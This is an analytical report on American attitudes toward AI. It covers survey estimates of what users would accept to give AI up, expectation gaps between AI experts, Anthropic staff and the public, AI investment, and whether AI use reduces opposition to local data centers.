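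Interviews by organizations that don't sell AI are scarcer, especially with people who don't use it. OpenResearch's *Introducing Whose AI* describes a new project that aims to help fill this gap. It argues that usage statistics capture non-use poorly. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) comes closer to the general public. In March and April, the polling firm asked 1,087 American adults open questions and recorded their spoken answers. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed".

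In many of the answers Slingshot published, people both praise AI and say they fear it. A 28-year-old Republican in New Jersey said, "It is really hard to do anything without it sometimes," then added that he did not know how much longer he could support it. A 52-year-old Democrat in Ohio was using AI more and more for work and entertainment but thought it could be very dangerous in the wrong hands. A musician objected to companies using artists' past work without paying current artists. Slingshot chose which answers to publish, but they help explain the gap between personal and societal judgments by showing that people who rely on AI can still resent or fear it.

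Others feel that AI's benefits are for someone else. *UK Compass*, which draws on British focus groups and a survey, quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." A chatbot free to everyone may do little to change that impression if she has no use for it.

### What it would take to give AI up

The price of a service usually gives some idea of what it is worth to people, but most people pay nothing for chatbots. Economists can instead ask how much money people would need to go without the service for a while. If someone would give up coffee for a month for $50 but not for $40, a month of coffee is worth between $40 and $50 to them beyond what they already pay, and this extra value is called consumer surplus.

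The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have applied this method to generative AI. They estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for Americans in 2024, according to an excerpt from their Wall Street Journal article in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The main AI companies' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method in detail. In March 2026 they asked some 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The economists then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the chance that a person accepts an offer of p dollars is

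1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where α and β are the numbers that best match the answers. The chance reaches one half when p equals e^(−α/β), which is the median value, the sum at which half of users would give AI up. To find the mean, the economists added up the share of users who would still refuse at each dollar from zero to $500.

The median was $11.48 a month and the mean was $124.50. To get a total for the country, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months:

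$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

The mean value American users place on AI ($124.50 a month) is far above the median ($11) because a minority value it very highly. Of the people offered $500, 12% turned it down. Counting each of them at only $500 adds $60 to the mean (0.12 × $500), or nearly half of it. If every user valued AI as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion. The typical user therefore gets much less than $124.50 of value a month, even though AI is worth at least $500 to some users.

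How often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it. After accounting for other differences, the median value was about $37 a month higher among regular users than infrequent users. People who used AI for work, technical help, finding information or practical guidance also valued it more. Making images and videos had no statistically significant link to value. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly value AI as a toy.

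*What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates that the total value of generative AI to its users reached $183 billion by July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The median value per user had risen quickly, from $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024 to $3.39 in July 2025, although the paper also gives the July figure as $2.27. But the growth in total value since March 2026 came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. People who start late may have less use for AI, or the fall may just be noise in the survey, since AI models did not get worse in those months.

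Several things could make these totals too high. Nobody in the survey gave up AI or received the money, and people often answer differently when the choice is real. They may also have asked for more than they would pay for the same thing, as with the University of Virginia's question about rebates. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for small payments, and 56% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may be more enthusiastic about AI than other users. Pew's survey eases that last concern somewhat, since about half of the AI users in it were daily users, while 44% of the Prolific sample said they used AI regularly.

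Other choices make the totals too low. The economists counted no more than $500 a month for any person. They also based the number of users on adults under 65, although nearly a quarter of older people use chatbots. And respondents may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and other products.

More seriously, the method measures what AI is worth to each user while everyone else keeps it. The job applicant might want $100 to give up her chatbot while 199 rivals keep theirs, even if all 200 would be just as happy with no chatbots at all. If they all gave the same answer, the total would be $20,000, even though the chatbots might be worth nothing to them as a group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out AI's harms and benefits to other people. It therefore measures personal usefulness, and the total could be large even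 if most Americans are right that AI is bad for society.

The median also suggests how large a bill increase AI users might accept. In POLITICO's January poll, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 a month to household bills. That is nearly as much as the median user would want for giving up AI. The comparison is loose, since a household may contain several users and rejecting one data center would not take away their chatbots. But even if people did treat a higher bill as the price of AI, a small increase would be enough for half of users to think AI was not worth it.

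### Who pays

Most users don't pay for AI. In the March survey, 25.5% of users had a paid subscription, including people whose employers paid for it. The economists estimate that 56% of adults under 65 use generative AI, so about 14% of all adults under 65 would have a paid subscription. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found a similar share, 16.1%, among 306 Americans, also recruited through Prolific. Both samples may well overstate how many Americans pay.

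Refusing to pay for AI is weak evidence that people find it useless. The subscription in that study's experiment cost $20 a month. Someone who values a chatbot at $15 would sensibly use the free version instead, and so would someone who values it at $200 but gets everything they need from the free version. For subscribers, the survey measures value beyond the price they already pay. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and would want another $30 to go without AI values it at $50.

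## How experts, AI company staff and investors compare with the public

The typical American user would give up AI for a month for about $11. People who work on AI expect far more from it, and investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Better information might persuade the public if these groups know something most people don't, but it probably won't if they simply expect to gain more from AI than most people will.

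### Pew's experts

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them and a third weren't sure. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (56%, compared with 17% of the public).

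The table adds figures on particular areas of life, some of them from EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*.

| Percentage who expect | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| A positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 |
| A positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| A positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 |
| A positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 |
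| A positive effect on elections | about 10 | about 10 |
| Fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |

The gap is widest on personal benefit, at 52 points. That may be partly because AI pays the experts' salaries.

Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, keeping those who confirmed that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered policy, ethics and social science as well as technical research, so the group included more than engineers. But there are no definitive figures on who makes up the field, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it, and the results represent only the experts who replied. Most of them had chosen a career in AI, which people who expect little good from it are less likely to do. Their knowledge of how AI works also does not make them experts on hospitals or the economy.

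The two groups differed much less about chatbots they had tried than about how they expect AI to affect their lives and their country. According to EMARKETER, 79% of the public who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat useful, compared with 91% of the experts.

EMARKETER also says experts overestimate how much people use AI, because 79% of experts thought people used it several times a day, while only 27% of the public reported doing so. But the experts may have been counting AI that people don't notice, such as the software that ranks a news feed.

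The jobs question can be compared with 2026, when the public's figure was seven points higher. Other comparisons are less reliable. The 24% who expected to benefit in 2024 and the 23% who expected a positive effect on themselves in 2026 were answering different questions, because the newer one let people say the effects would be equally good and bad. Pew also asked about the United States in 2024 and about society in 2026. The experts' answers are two years old as well, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

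### Anthropic's staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 10,980 American adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations of what it would do next.

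| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |

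*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes how the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public through a voluntary online panel, which missed adults who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public said they didn't know, and the researchers left those answers out. If a similar share were unsure about the Nobel-level discovery, only 31% to 34% of all adults expected one. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip a question.

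Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. Most results hardly changed, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%.

The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026). The median staff member's answers imply that the American economy will grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's imply 5.4%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the difference. Even the public's figure is more than three times the Congressional Budget Office's long-run forecast of 1.7% a year. But nobody in the survey gave a growth forecast, and the one their answers produced would probably surprise many of them.

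### Experience, selection and shares

Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experiences of AI. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in both groups. The groups therefore seem to reason alike about unemployment, but from different experiences. The alternative Sacher and colleagues considered is that the groups hold different theories of the economy. In that case, an Anthropic engineer and a bookkeeper who both expected AI to take over half their work would disagree about unemployment. The engineer might believe, for example, that people who lose work to AI will quickly find something else.

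AI company staff and the public certainly differ in how much they use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By contrast, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of American employees use AI at least once a week. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every few days has much less reason than an Anthropic employee to think AI could do most of their job.

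This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it directly. A shared view of automation and unemployment rules out one source of disagreement, but it doesn't explain why staff expect so much automation.

AI company staff may have expected AI to become powerful before they were hired. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Someone who thinks AI will never be more than a better search engine has little reason to work there. Researchers could survey new recruits on their first day and again a year later to see how much working there changes their views. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The gains at work are therefore not just a result of hiring enthusiasts, but it is still unclear how much they changed anyone's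 forecasts.

Money could also affect what staff believe. In describing the company's divisions, Nolan mentions "IPO hopefuls", people looking forward to its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public). Staff answered the survey three months before that sale, and any who owned shares could become richer if AI turned out as capable as they predicted. But financial interest does not easily explain why staff connected AI with unemployment, since that connection does little to promote AI.

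Pew found that experts' opinions varied with their employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies and 59% of the public. Working in the industry may make people trust it more, or people who already trust it may be more likely to join.

Anthropic's study also asked mainly about what AI will be able to do, while Pew asked whether it would be good for people. An employee can expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think AI might turn out badly. Given Anthropic's history, some of its staff presumably think both.

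### Forecasters outside the companies

Experts outside the AI companies tend to expect slower change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming AI reaches this milestone this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

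These dates look cautious beside the Anthropic staff's expectations for 2030, but they refer to a much harder test. AI could do 80% of an engineer's current work long before it could diagnose better than the best surgeons, argue better than the best barristers and write better books than the best novelists. The panel also answered before the rapid progress of the following months, so some members might now give earlier dates.

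An earlier exercise by the same institute is better evidence on whether information would close the gap. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median estimates were at first 5% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The two groups then read each other's reasoning, with rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%, so the groups ended further apart.

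The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge. The Asterisk essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people rely on beliefs they have formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

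If well-informed people still disagree after dozens of hours of study, an advertising campaign is unlikely to persuade the public of the industry's view. But the participants were arguing about the distant future, where evidence is scarce. People might change their minds more easily about something they could see for themselves, such as whether AI has shortened the wait for a scan.

### What investors are betting on

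Investors appear overwhelmingly confident in AI, but their confidence is about profits. Someone who buys shares in an AI company is betting that its future profits will justify the price, so whether AI is good for society matters to that bet only if it affects those profits.

Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors on November 10, 2026, according to its *Announcements*. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion in total. The first day's closing price valued the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors' valuation soon changed. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by December 4.

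Share prices also differ from polls because people with more money have more influence on them, and people who think AI is useless mostly don't buy the shares. An enthusiastic minority can therefore support a very high price in a country where most people are doubtful.

American households cannot be the main source of the revenue these investors expect. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 25.5% of an estimated 115.33 million users had a paid subscription. If each subscription cost $20 a month, they would bring in about $7 billion a year:

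115.33 million × 0.255 × $20 × 12 ≈ $7.1 billion

That is less than 1% of the $828 billion that the five large builders could spend on capital projects in 2026. Some of that money is for other things, and the buildings and equipment will last for years. But even over ten years, subscriptions at that level would bring in less than a tenth of the $828 billion. The builders must be counting on other sources of revenue, such as businesses, advertisers and customers abroad.

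Selling AI to businesses can be very profitable without most people noticing a benefit. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $2 million a year for software that processes claims, and saves $5 million in wages. The insurer's owners are $3 million better off, while the clerks who lose their jobs are worse off. If premiums stay the same, customers gain nothing except perhaps a quicker reply. Competition may eventually force premiums down, though few customers would know that AI was the reason.

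The public can also gain more than companies or investors do. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that Americans got far more value from generative AI in 2024 than the main companies earned from it in the US. Investors can even lose money on something the public then uses for generations, as many did in the British railway boom of the 1840s. Profits, whether high or low, are therefore a poor measure of public benefit.

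Businesses may also be slow to gain from the AI they buy. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026) reports a discussion at Harvard in September with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist. McCrory said the range of tasks that models can complete by themselves doubles about every four to seven months, but companies must first pay to reorganize their work and data before they become more productive. He estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. A delay between spending and gains would explain why investment is heavy even though many chief executives told PwC they were getting nothing from AI. However, Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in this explanation, and a forecast of later gains can be used to excuse disappointing results for a long time.

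### Is the public uninformed?

People in the industry may be tempted to conclude that the public would be more favorable if it understood AI better. Some of Pew's evidence supports this. A third of adults weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them, and people seemed not to have thought about some fairly obvious risks to jobs. Only 33% expected fewer truck drivers, for example, compared with 62% of experts. (About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers.)

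People may also fear unemployment more than the evidence warrants. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted McCrory's view that unemployment would not be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". He had found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. But unemployment figures can miss people whom companies never hire. Anthropic had earlier reported tentative signs of slower hiring of recent graduates and other early-career workers, and Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

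In other respects, the public seems reasonably well informed. Its view of what AI can do now is close to that of Anthropic's staff. In Anthropic's large survey of late 2025, 75% of Americans rated AI as good as or better than humans at research, according to OraCore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. Rainie and Anderson found that 63% thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine or would within five years, while 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. Most people's answers don't imply an economic collapse either. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the typical respondent's answers imply an economy 10% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment of around 5%, compared with about 4.1% when McCrory spoke.

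Knowledge also doesn't explain some large disagreements among the experts. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected this. Female experts were closer to women in general (24 points apart) than to the men in their own field (27 points). The experts also shared many of the public's worries. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and similar shares were highly concerned about inaccurate information (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and biased decisions (55% of each).

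Using AI heavily doesn't always reassure people either. Among Claude users, those whose work had sped up most were generally the most worried about losing that work. This is a paradox, as Werner calls it in *AI & the Economy*, only if people who know AI well should fear it less.

Experts and the public may also have different questions in mind. An expert who says AI will be good for the economy may be thinking of total output, while a receptionist may be thinking of her wages. The clearest evidence comes from an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). People who thought AI would bring faster economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by 30.4 points. Growth was the only one of the six measures, which included AI's effects on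 society and quality of life, with a positive balance. Many people evidently expect AI to make the country richer without expecting to share in the gains.

Anthropic's own economists have modeled a future like that. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, economic growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. If Y is what national income would have been without AI and Z is what it becomes, workers as a group earn as much as before only when

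0.45 × Z = 0.60 × Y, so Z = 1.33 × Y

The economy would have to be a third larger for workers to break even. The owners of capital, whose share has risen from 40% to 55%, would then receive about 83% more. The State of AI, a website, uses the paper's results to put the owners' gain at 81.4%, which suggests that almost all the extra income goes to them. Many workers own some stock through their pensions, but most don't own enough to make up for a lost job. Korinek and colleagues also include a modest scenario in which AI changes little by 2030, so this scenario is a possibility rather than a forecast.

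McCrory told the Harvard audience that AI would probably widen inequality between capital and labor. He said it would probably also widen inequality among workers, because the people adopting it most are already highly paid. He described a finding that stronger models systematically got better terms when negotiating with weaker ones, and that people did not notice the imbalance. A shopper who uses a free chatbot to negotiate with a retailer's expensive one could therefore pay more, even if they find AI convenient.

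The October survey doesn't prove that people judge AI mainly by who gains, since someone may doubt that AI will create jobs without thinking her own is in danger. But Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some people will use AI for daily chores and still have lasting concerns about what it will do to society. Showing these people that AI is more capable than they thought would not necessarily make them like it more. Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who think AI can do more of their own work expect higher unemployment. If the public came to share the staff's expectations for 2030, it might well become more worried about jobs.

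## Whether finding AI useful makes people accept data centers

About half of American adults use chatbots, and most users say chatbots help them, so pollsters can check whether people who benefit from AI mind data centers less. The best survey on the question found that users oppose a nearby data center almost as often as non-users do. Some less rigorous surveys found that users are much more accepting. Researchers have also run experiments on attitudes toward data centers, but apparently none changed how useful AI was to participants.

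### Users and non-users in the Annenberg survey

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Nearly all (1,241) took part both times. They belong to a panel whose members the pollster picked at random, which is better than relying on volunteers, as many polls on data centers do.

The full results, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), group people by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Light users had done so "once or twice" or "a few times", and heavy users had done so "many times" or "almost every day". The table shows percentages of each group.

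| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country badly, spring | 46 | 47 | 34 |
| Expect AI to affect the country badly, summer | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Oppose a local data center, spring | 53 | 48 | 48 |
| Oppose a local data center, summer | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Strongly oppose one, summer | 51 | 44 | 41 |
| Support one, spring | 18 | 19 | 26 |
| Support one, summer | 11 | 14 | 17 |

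In the summer, non-users were nearly twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to harm the country. The gap remained after the Annenberg Public Policy Center accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. But non-users were only four percentage points more likely to oppose a local data center. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, said that "even heavy AI users seem to be concerned about these very concrete worries."

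Heavy users were no more hopeful than non-users about AI's effects on jobs, privacy or household utility costs. In both groups, just under 60% expected AI to be bad for jobs and almost 70% expected it to be bad for privacy. In the spring, 38% of heavy users and 34% of non-users expected it to be bad for household utility costs. The local view can easily explain why someone who uses AI every day and thinks it will benefit the country still doesn't want a data center that might raise their bills.

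### How large an effect the survey could miss

The survey included only 253 non-users and 483 heavy users in the summer, so the four-point gap is imprecise. If both groups were simple random samples, its margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 253 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 483) ≈ 0.074

or about 7 points. Annenberg also weighted the answers to match the population, which makes them less precise. Its adjustment for this, a design effect of 1.67, multiplies the margin by √1.67, or about 1.3, and brings it to between 9 and 10 points. Heavy users could therefore be as much as 13 points less opposed than non-users, or about 5 points more opposed.

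Other rows of the table suggest that finding AI useful may make people slightly more accepting of data centers. Heavy users were less likely to be strongly opposed and more likely to be in favor. But each difference is about as large as its margin of error, and the spring results are not independent confirmation because they come from mostly the same people.

We would also expect a small gap if using AI reduces opposition only by improving people's opinion of AI. That opinion seems to matter. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports that people who viewed AI favorably supported a data center in their community by 52% to 21%, while the public as a whole was split 36% to 32%. The poll is probably early, since later polls found far less support.

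Annenberg's finding that opposition to a local data center was 4 points higher among non-users is compatible with a real but weak effect of using AI. In its summer survey, the share of people who expect AI to harm the country was 25 points higher among non-users than among heavy users. If these pessimists are 25 points more likely than everyone else to oppose a local data center, opposition should be about 6 points higher among non-users (0.25 × 25), close to the 4 points observed.

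A weak effect may help the industry little more than no effect would. Non-users are 21% of adults. If their opposition to data centers fell 4 points to match that of heavy users, national opposition would fall by less than one point (0.21 × 4). Even if the true gap between the two groups were 13 points, national opposition would fall by less than three.

### Why use is an imperfect measure of usefulness

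Annenberg asked how often people used AI, not how useful they found it. An employee whose company makes her use a chatbot every day counts as a heavy user even if it wastes her time. The freelancer who got the right diagnosis after nine years might count as a light user if he had asked only a few questions that month. The patient whose doctor has more time for her because of AI may be a non-user. People may also have differed on whether reading the AI summaries above search results counted as using AI.

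These mismatches make the effect of usefulness look smaller than it is. Suppose 75% of heavy users and 10% of non-users find AI useful, and that finding it useful lowers opposition by 10 points. The gap between the groups would be only 6.5 points:

(0.75 − 0.10) × 10 = 6.5

A better test would compare users who say AI helps them a lot with equally frequent users who say it doesn't. Pew has asked chatbot users whether chatbots help them and has asked about data centers, so a pollster could easily put both questions in one survey.

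Causation could also run the other way, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. This may have happened in Annenberg's panel. Between spring and summer, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Non-users became more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, while light users became less pessimistic. These shifts would occur if some pessimistic light users stopped using AI. If so, part of the difference in outlook between users and non-users comes from who chooses to use AI, and getting more people to use it would change fewer minds than the table suggests.

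Annenberg also found that people's use of AI in the spring didn't predict their opposition to data centers in the summer. This makes it less likely that using AI wins people over after a delay, at least within a few months.

### Surveys that found a larger gap

The main evidence on the other side is the Caltech survey of December 2025, which had a larger sample than Annenberg's. Clark and Halsey report that moderate and high users of AI were "20% more supportive" of a local data center and 20% less likely to oppose one. They may mean 20 percentage points, which would be a very large gap in support given how few people supported one. If they mean a fifth more, the gap in support would be only two or three points. The gap in opposition would be more than ten points either way.

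All the Caltech respondents had just read how much water and electricity a large data center used. Perhaps people who use AI were less put off by those figures because they had some idea of what the water and electricity were for. Or perhaps users really were more accepting in December 2025, and the difference shrank as opposition spread.

The gap between AI users and non-users is widest in Reach3 Insights' *What Americans Think About AI and the Data Centers Powering It*, where 43% of users and 12% of non-users supported a local data center. Reach3, a market research firm, surveyed people only in ZIP codes that had large data centers or were being considered for them. Only about a third of those in places with an active debate knew about it, though the people surveyed had more reason than most to have thought about the question.

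Non-users in the Reach3 survey were unusually hostile to AI. Only 14% said they liked it, compared with 79% of users, and only 6% thought it would have a positive impact on society. Comparing users with non-users in this survey is therefore close to comparing people who like AI with people who don't. Men were also much more positive about AI than women (72% against 46%) and about twice as likely to support a local data center (42% against 20%). If men made up a larger share of users than of non-users, gender could explain some of the gap between the two groups. Reach3 does not give its sample size or mention adjusting for such differences, so its 31-point gap is much weaker evidence than Annenberg's 4-point one.

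Another Reach3 result suggests why users might not want more data centers even if AI helps them. While 81% of respondents said AI helps them get things done faster, 72% would accept slower and less advanced AI services if that reduced pressure on local energy, water and infrastructure, so at least half must have said both. These respondents seem to value what AI already does more than what another data center would add.

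Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) also shows that many people who use AI do not support the build-out. In a late May survey of 1,000 adults, 73.4% said they used AI at least once a month and 26.5% said they never did. When asked, with no neutral option, about continuing to build data centers in the United States, 62.2% were opposed and only 5.9% were strongly supportive.

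Verasight did not publish separate results for users and non-users, but 62.2% of adults opposed building more data centers anywhere in the country, and only 26.5% did not use AI. Even if every non-user was opposed, at least 35.7% of adults use AI and still oppose building more, which is nearly half of all users. The question was about the whole country, so these users were not objecting only to data centers near them.

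Opponents also seem more willing to act than supporters. In Verasight's other May survey, 40.1% of respondents said they would consider signing a petition against a data center in their community, while fewer than one in ten would consider doing anything to support one.

### Opposition rose among users too

If the usefulness view is right, support should also grow as more people use AI. Annenberg's panel is a poor test of this because its members reported using AI less in the summer than in the spring, whereas other pollsters have found growth over longer periods. Opposition to data centers rose by 11 or 12 points among the panel's non-users, light users and heavy users alike, so whatever changed people's minds apparently affected all three groups about equally.

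Expectations of AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation barely changed over the same months, which fits the local view best.

Annenberg's figures show no sign that opposition grew most among the people who dislike AI most, as it should have if a long-standing dislike of AI were behind the rise. Non-users were more pessimistic than heavy users, but their opposition rose by about the same amount. Opposition rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, the least pessimistic age group, and by 12 among people under 30, the most pessimistic. The margins of error on these changes are roughly 10 points, so the order could easily be wrong. Even so, if people who already disliked AI had driven the rise, the figures should show some sign of it.

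### Young adults

Young adults seem to be the clearest evidence against the view that finding AI useful makes people accept data centers. People under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots in Pew's survey and the most likely to oppose a local data center in Annenberg's. In the summer, 70% of them opposed one, compared with 60% of people aged 30 to 49, 58% aged 50 to 64 and 57% aged 65 and over. The University of Virginia's June survey also found intense opposition among young adults.

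But in Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 46% of people aged 30 to 49. Reach3 found lower use at ages 18 to 24 (40%) than at ages 25 to 34 (77%), and only 19% of its Gen Z adults supported a local data center. If Reach3 is right, the youngest adults use AI less than people slightly older and like data centers less, as we would expect if finding AI useful makes people accept data centers.

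Other polls found a different pattern. Gallup saw no meaningful difference by age in March. In February, Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters about a data center in their community. According to Martin Davis's column *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, support was 40% among people aged 18 to 34, highest at ages 35 to 49 (45%), and lowest among people over 65 (27%). Annenberg surveyed people at about the same time and found more support among those 65 and over (33%) than among those under 30 (10%). Echelon surveyed only voters and used a wider youngest group, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain such a large gap.

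If young adults really are the most opposed, their other answers to Annenberg may help explain why. Two-thirds of those under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with about a third of those 65 and over. In the spring, 53% of the younger group expected it to be bad for household utility costs, compared with 25% of the older group. Young adults were also more worried about jobs. In Verasight's late May survey, only 27.4% of adults under 30 thought they faced no risk of losing their job to AI, compared with 71.7% of those 65 and over, many of whom presumably have no job to lose. Young adults thus have more of the worries behind both the local view and the distrust view, and these worries could outweigh whatever they gain from chatbots.

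Age differences could hide only a small effect of AI use on opposition to data centers. Younger people use AI more and oppose data centers more, but if opposition depended only on age, Annenberg's heavy users would be just one or two points more opposed than its non-users.

### The uses of AI people value

A chatbot that tidies up emails may not be useful enough to make people accept data centers. To find out where people expect AI to do good, Annenberg asked about its impact over the next ten years on 13 areas. It asked about seven of them in the spring and six in the summer. The table shows the percentage who expected a positive impact minus the percentage who expected a negative one.

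| Area | Net |
|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | −7 |
| Education and skills | −11 |
| The economy | −19 |
| Creative arts | −21 |
| Household utility costs | −24 |
| Mental health | −31 |
| Environment | −33 |
| US competition with China | −38 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | −39 |
| Jobs | −46 |
| Children's safety online | −50 |
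| Privacy and data security | −63 |

Medical research was the only area in which more people expected benefit than harm. Even among non-users, 31% expected benefit and 27% expected harm. Among heavy users, the figures were 72% and 10%.

The rest of the list may make the public look more pessimistic than it is. Annenberg did not ask about shopping or business in general. FiftyPlusOne reports that in Echelon's February survey, people expected AI to do more good than harm in business, work and shopping. Some of Annenberg's items are also hard to interpret. A person who says AI will have a negative impact on competition with China might mean the United States will fall behind, or that the rivalry will get worse.

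Still, the table helps explain how someone can find AI useful but see little reason to build more of it. People most hope that AI will improve medicine, but few of them have seen it do so yet. Most of the harms they expect would affect them or their children directly.

### Whether a data center's purpose matters

In August, Public First and ITIF asked 2,007 adults about data centers with different purposes and about ten kinds of local development. New housing had the highest net support, at 43 points, followed by roads (30), solar farms (25), warehouses and wind farms (21 each), train stations (18), shopping malls (16), office complexes (10), and power plants and other electric infrastructure (2). Data centers came last at minus 20, and were the only kind of development that more people opposed than supported.

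For the question about purpose, the pollsters asked whether people supported building more of each of the following in America.

| | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42 | 24 | +18 |
| Data centers for storing government data | 37 | 26 | +11 |
| Offices where an American tech company would open an AI lab | 34 | 29 | +5 |
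| Data centers for training AI | 31 | 33 | −2 |

ITIF says in its press release that a majority supported data centers for banking or streaming, but its table shows 42% support. The release does not mention random assignment. If the same people rated all four uses, some may have rated AI data centers lower because they had just approved of banking ones. Support was 26 points lower for AI than for banking among people planning to vote Democrat in the midterms, and 13 points lower among those planning to vote Republican.

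People rated two similar buildings very differently when one was for AI, which is evidence for the distrust view. The AI laboratory is even better evidence, because people rated it lower than data centers for banking even though it is an office and doesn't need unusual amounts of water or power. Local burdens explain these results less well, though some people may have assumed that training AI takes more electricity.

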